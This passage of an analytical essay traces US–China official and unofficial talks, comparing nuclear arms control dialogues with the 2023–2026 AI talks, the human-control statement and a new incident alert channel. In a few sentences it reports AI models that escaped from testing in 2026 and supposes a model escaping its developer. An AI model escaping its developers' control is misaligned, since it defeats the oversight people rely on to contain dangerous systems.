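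Roberts, a regular participant in the unofficial dialogue, worked at the Pentagon under President Obama from 2009 to 2013. In those years the administration published a Nuclear Posture Review that emphasised strategic stability with China, one of the dialogue's main subjects, and invited Beijing to hold high-level, sustained talks about it. Experts from both countries favoured such talks, but none took place. Some Chinese experts blamed Beijing's silence on the Americans, who in their view had never defined strategic stability precisely enough.

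Leaders also influenced experts. In 2010 Hu said that China might consider new arms control measures "when conditions are right", and Chinese specialists then produced a lot of work on what those conditions might be.

Nuclear security was an exception to the lack of official contact. Officials were so busy with it during the Obama years that the unofficial group found it too sensitive to keep on the agenda. Beijing was evidently willing to hold official talks about nuclear theft and terrorism, but not about the two countries' own arsenals.

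The first Trump administration pressed China to join arms control talks with Russia, and China refused. Official talks resumed under President Biden on 6 November 2023, when Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, met Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, in Washington. China suspended the talks in July 2024, before a second round was held, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The same grievance had ended contacts between the two countries' defence ministries 16 years earlier.

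### Geneva and the human-control statement

Nine days after Stewart and Sun met, Biden and Xi agreed at their summit in San Francisco to start official talks on AI. Fudan University dates intergovernmental cooperation on AI from that summit. Delegations from the two governments met in Geneva six months later. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

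Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, share Singer's complaint that American technical experts faced Chinese foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had seen earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing the risks of a technology. If so, it made sense for Beijing to send an official who handled relations with the United States.

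Hass calls the meeting "shambolic". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser at the time, is less harsh. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. They did not hold a second round in the eight months before Biden left office.

The official talks did produce one sentence, in which Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" at a summit in Lima in November 2024. According to Sullivan, this took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to be sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so Beijing openly differed from Moscow by agreeing to it.

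MacCarthy and Schonander think less bargaining was involved. In their view, each country had its own reasons for keeping humans in control and would have done so whatever the other did, so the two governments were negotiating only when and how to announce it. That is compatible with Sullivan's account, since a government can hold a policy for years and still be reluctant to declare it jointly with a rival.

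The timing is also odd. China suspended the arms control talks four months before the Lima summit, but if Sullivan's dates are right, its diplomats must have kept negotiating a sentence about AI and nuclear weapons after that.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The US and Chinese governments held no official AI talks in 2025. Fudan's chronology places the interruption after Trump's return to the White House, but the Biden administration and Beijing had already gone more than half a year without arranging another meeting. Xiao finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without official AI talks.

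Chinese experts were publicly asking for talks by early 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* mentions that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for the official dialogue to resume, and that Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at Munich in February. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to April, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. In May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations also cited Mythos as a sign of how quickly the risks were growing.

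Trump and Xi agreed on an official dialogue in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Bessent said its purpose would be to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. He expected it to start within four to eight weeks, but it took four months.

Bessent led the American side, as *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had reported he would. His counterpart was He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of trade negotiations with the United States. They met in Manhattan during the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, and China's Commerce Ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that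 the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

Beijing accepted within a week. At the end of Xi's state visit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House called it "Super Intelligence", a term Trump prefers, while the Chinese government called it AI, even though experts had been comparing definitions for seven years. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the new term.

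China Daily reported that Kyle Chan and Matt Sheehan hoped the next round, due in November, would make the dialogue structured and continuing. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. These details matter more than the connection itself, because an official in Beijing who heard that an American model had escaped from its developer would need someone to judge how dangerous the model was and someone with the authority to act. Asia Society had warned that the leaders' endorsement would produce "a channel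 rather than a process" if there were no agencies able to do such things.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving at least two versions of the commitment, one that humans are always involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another that no "major military operation" begins without a human.

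The two promises differ considerably. A drone that chooses and destroys a single tank on its own would break the first, but probably not the second if a general had ordered the offensive. The Reuters report quotes no Chinese official on the wording. The broader promise, if Beijing confirms it, will go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covers only nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether officials also held the November round of the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

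### Did the experts put AI on the agenda?

An anonymous American who took part in the Thailand meeting made the strongest claim for unofficial talks, telling DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the seven results that the leaders announced in San Francisco in 2023. The subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders.

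The participant said the talks had influence because former officials told their old colleagues about them, sometimes over a beer, and hoped that the Chinese were doing the same. The participant assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information for Chinese intelligence, but he or she did not mind, because a report sent that way would travel faster.

This is a plausible account of how ideas reach officials, and a former senior official would know the American side. But the participant was crediting a project they had worked on for years, and could only guess what happened in Beijing. The briefings DefenseScoop describes in most detail were with Pentagon policy and technology offices and took place around the Thailand meeting in May 2024, half a year after the summit. DefenseScoop does not name the organisers, so the claim cannot count as evidence for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue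 in particular.

The American and Chinese governments also had reasons to discuss AI in November 2023 that did not depend on unofficial dialogues. ChatGPT had been public for about a year, and two weeks before the summit both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at a conference at Bletchley Park in England. The experts may have made officials less nervous about raising military AI with a rival. That is more believable than the claim that they put AI on the agenda, but no official has confirmed it.

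Sullivan would be the best person to confirm the participant's claim. In an article that covers both Geneva and the human-control statement, he calls Track II talks valuable and wants them to continue, but he does not credit them with either. This is only weak evidence against the claim. As a former national security adviser, he might remember officials' work better than outsiders' work. And if governments can deny any part in unofficial talks, as Edelman says in the Brookings podcast, they can also use ideas from those talks without acknowledging them.

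The dates are a stronger reason to doubt that unofficial talks bring about official ones. Between the Geneva meeting and the Manhattan one, the Brookings–Tsinghua group held five rounds, in Bali, Venice, Munich, Dubai and Munich again. The experts kept meeting at roughly the same pace while official contact stopped and restarted, so their meetings cannot explain the timing of official contact. A presidential summit and the alarm over Mythos, which came within six weeks of each other, explain it better.

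A Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026 came closer to the official talks. Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society took part, and AI was on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The presidents had already agreed in May to hold the official dialogue, so this meeting could at most have helped officials prepare for it.

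### Where the human-control wording came from

The closest known match for the language of the 2024 statement is an earlier government text, which makes it less likely that the experts supplied that language. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon made much the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that year.

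The Biden–Xi statement repeats the words "maintain human control" but applies them only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The three Western governments had also included the steps that inform that decision, such as assessing whether a warning is genuine, and the steps that carry it out. This is consistent with American officials starting from their existing policy and the Chinese accepting only the least demanding part of it, but neither government has published the drafts.

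The experts' published texts are further from the official statement. In 2020 Fu and Allen discussed human oversight of AI weapons in general. Gardels, in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, wrote about a dialogue that might lead to a code of conduct, a much larger project than the official statement's one sentence about nuclear weapons. The Brookings and CISS glossaries defined "meaningful human control", but they came out in August 2024, when by Sullivan's account the negotiations had been going on for at least nine months. The official statement also leaves out "meaningful", which the two teams had defined differently.

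The group had talked about AI and nuclear weapons in its earliest exercises, and Lu Chuanying remembered almost everyone insisting on keeping humans involved. Chinese participants might have passed this on, which could have reassured officials that the Americans were not trying to trap them. But few people outside the dialogue would have disagreed with the principle either. In the only documented case of one side borrowing from the other, the unofficial group used the official statement as the starting point for its meeting in Dubai in November 2025.

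The statement does not seem to have originated at the Geneva meeting either, although the newsletter on the 2026 dialogue says the meeting produced it. The negotiations lasted more than a year and ended in November 2024, so they must have begun by the time of the San Francisco summit, six months before Geneva.

### Where the incident line came from

Experts have a stronger claim to credit for the incident channel, because several of them publicly proposed one first. Ruhl (2024) argued for one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, a few weeks after Geneva. Xiao recommended a way to communicate about AI incidents on 12 May 2026, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan called for incident reporting and early warning two days later. Kahl had proposed standard ways to communicate when an AI system does something unintended.

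MacCarthy and Schonander's July article comes even closer to what the governments did. It recommends that the two countries exchange testing methods and keep export controls out of the talks, and suggests that either side might contact the other between meetings if something urgent happened. Bessent's plans in September and November included all three.

But experts recommended many things in 2026, so some were likely to match whatever the governments chose. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the September meeting discuss how fast companies should develop the most advanced AI, which neither government's announcement mentions. Xiao had also suggested joint or parallel exercises and work on terminology, and the announcements mention neither. Support for keeping chips off the agenda extended well beyond the dialogue community.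 Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants much tighter export controls, also recommended it.

Officials also don't need scholars to explain hotlines to them, given the Cold War precedent. The US–China channel seems to have a different purpose, too. Unofficial groups had mainly discussed accidents with AI weapons, such as a machine killing a foreign pilot, whereas Bessent spoke of prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's models. Such warnings could cover a military accident, but they sound more like a response to Mythos and to the models that escaped from testing in the summer of 2026.

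Xiao and her colleagues may still have helped inside China. Beijing accepted Bessent's proposal in less than a week, though it had spent more than a year on the human-control statement. The proposal would have been easier to accept because Chinese scholars had been recommending the idea since May.

### People who changed sides of the table

Experts who join a government can bring their experience of unofficial talks with them. Roberts is the clearest example, and the AI talks have no equivalent. Kahl and Fu moved in the other direction. Kahl left the Pentagon in 2023 and later took over the Brookings delegation, and Fu left the Foreign Ministry before chairing CISS. Both brought useful contacts and knowledge of how officials think into the dialogue, but no known member of either team has gone on to negotiate officially about AI.

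Chhabra is a possible link because he worked at Brookings before joining the White House, but there is no evidence that he took part in the dialogue with CISS. Bessent and He Lifeng come from finance and trade and have no known connection with the nuclear or AI dialogues.

The comparison gives little support to the idea that personal links are decisive. Official nuclear talks did not follow even though one of the nuclear experts was in the Pentagon, while official AI talks took place without the AI experts having anyone comparable in office.

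### Why Beijing returned to AI talks sooner

Beijing took at least as long to hold a first official meeting on AI as on nuclear weapons, counting from the start of regular unofficial talks on each subject. The two subjects differed greatly in how long it then took to hold a second official meeting.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regular unofficial talks began | April 2004 | October 2019 |
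| First official meeting after that | April 2008, at the Pentagon | May 2024, in Geneva |
| Time between the two | 4 years | 4 years and 7 months |
| Why no second meeting soon followed | Arms sale to Taiwan | None arranged before Biden left office; no talks in 2025 |
| Next meeting | None between the defence ministries by 2020; diplomats met in November 2023 | September 2026, after 28 months |

This is partly because the danger now comes from third parties. Bessent presented the 2026 dialogue as a way to keep powerful models from non-state groups, and Edelman heard the same worry from Chinese counterparts. Terrorists with nuclear material posed a similar threat, and governments that would not discuss their arsenals did cooperate on nuclear security. The Manhattan talks may therefore be more fairly compared to the official work on nuclear security, which Beijing also accepted, than to the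 dialogue on strategic stability, which it refused. But the threat from third parties does not explain the human-control statement, which concerns the two governments' own weapons.

China also faced greater demands in the nuclear talks. Washington wanted to discuss the size and purpose of Chinese forces, while Beijing thought the stronger country should disclose information about its forces first. The AI dialogue, by contrast, commits each side to "exchange views". China is also much closer to the United States in AI than it was in nuclear weapons, so it has less reason to fear that talks will expose its weakness. Chinese officials had repeated some of their arguments about arms control since the 1990s, while their positions on AI were newer and easier to adjust. That flexibility was limited, since the two sides took more than a year to agree on a single sentence about human control.

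Leaders' interest mattered, but the failures after 1996 and 2006 had shown that a summit agreement is not enough. In 2026 Trump and Xi also gave their officials a timetable by planning four meetings between May and December. Hass argued in the podcast that announcing AI talks in May, with another summit due in September, had created an expectation of progress by then. The Manhattan session took place three days before Xi's visit began. By contrast, after Bush made the suggestion to Hu in 2006, the defence ministries took two years to hold their seminar.

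Chinese officials had resisted official nuclear talks partly because they did not want nuclear weapons to define the US–China relationship. If Geopolitechs is right, they thought AI talks would make the relationship look more cooperative, so attending was useful to them even when a meeting achieved little.

The remaining explanation, that officials had learned from the nuclear dialogues, has the least evidence. Sullivan thinks the history of arms control has some merit as a guide to AI, but he is referring to the Cold War agreements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take their model from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in attending.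 Lessons from the 2024 Geneva meeting are easier to detect. The Chinese had used it to complain about export controls, and in 2026 the two sides left chips out.

The official AI talks are part of trade negotiations, however, so a tariff dispute could interrupt them. This arrangement survived when the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The summit went ahead, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described hand-holding and a brief hug. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) still counted the new chip rules and the unfinished tariff deal among the threats to the relationship. The official AI dialogue has not yet been tested by a large US arms sale to Taiwan. Such sales stopped official nuclear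 talks in 2008 and 2024.
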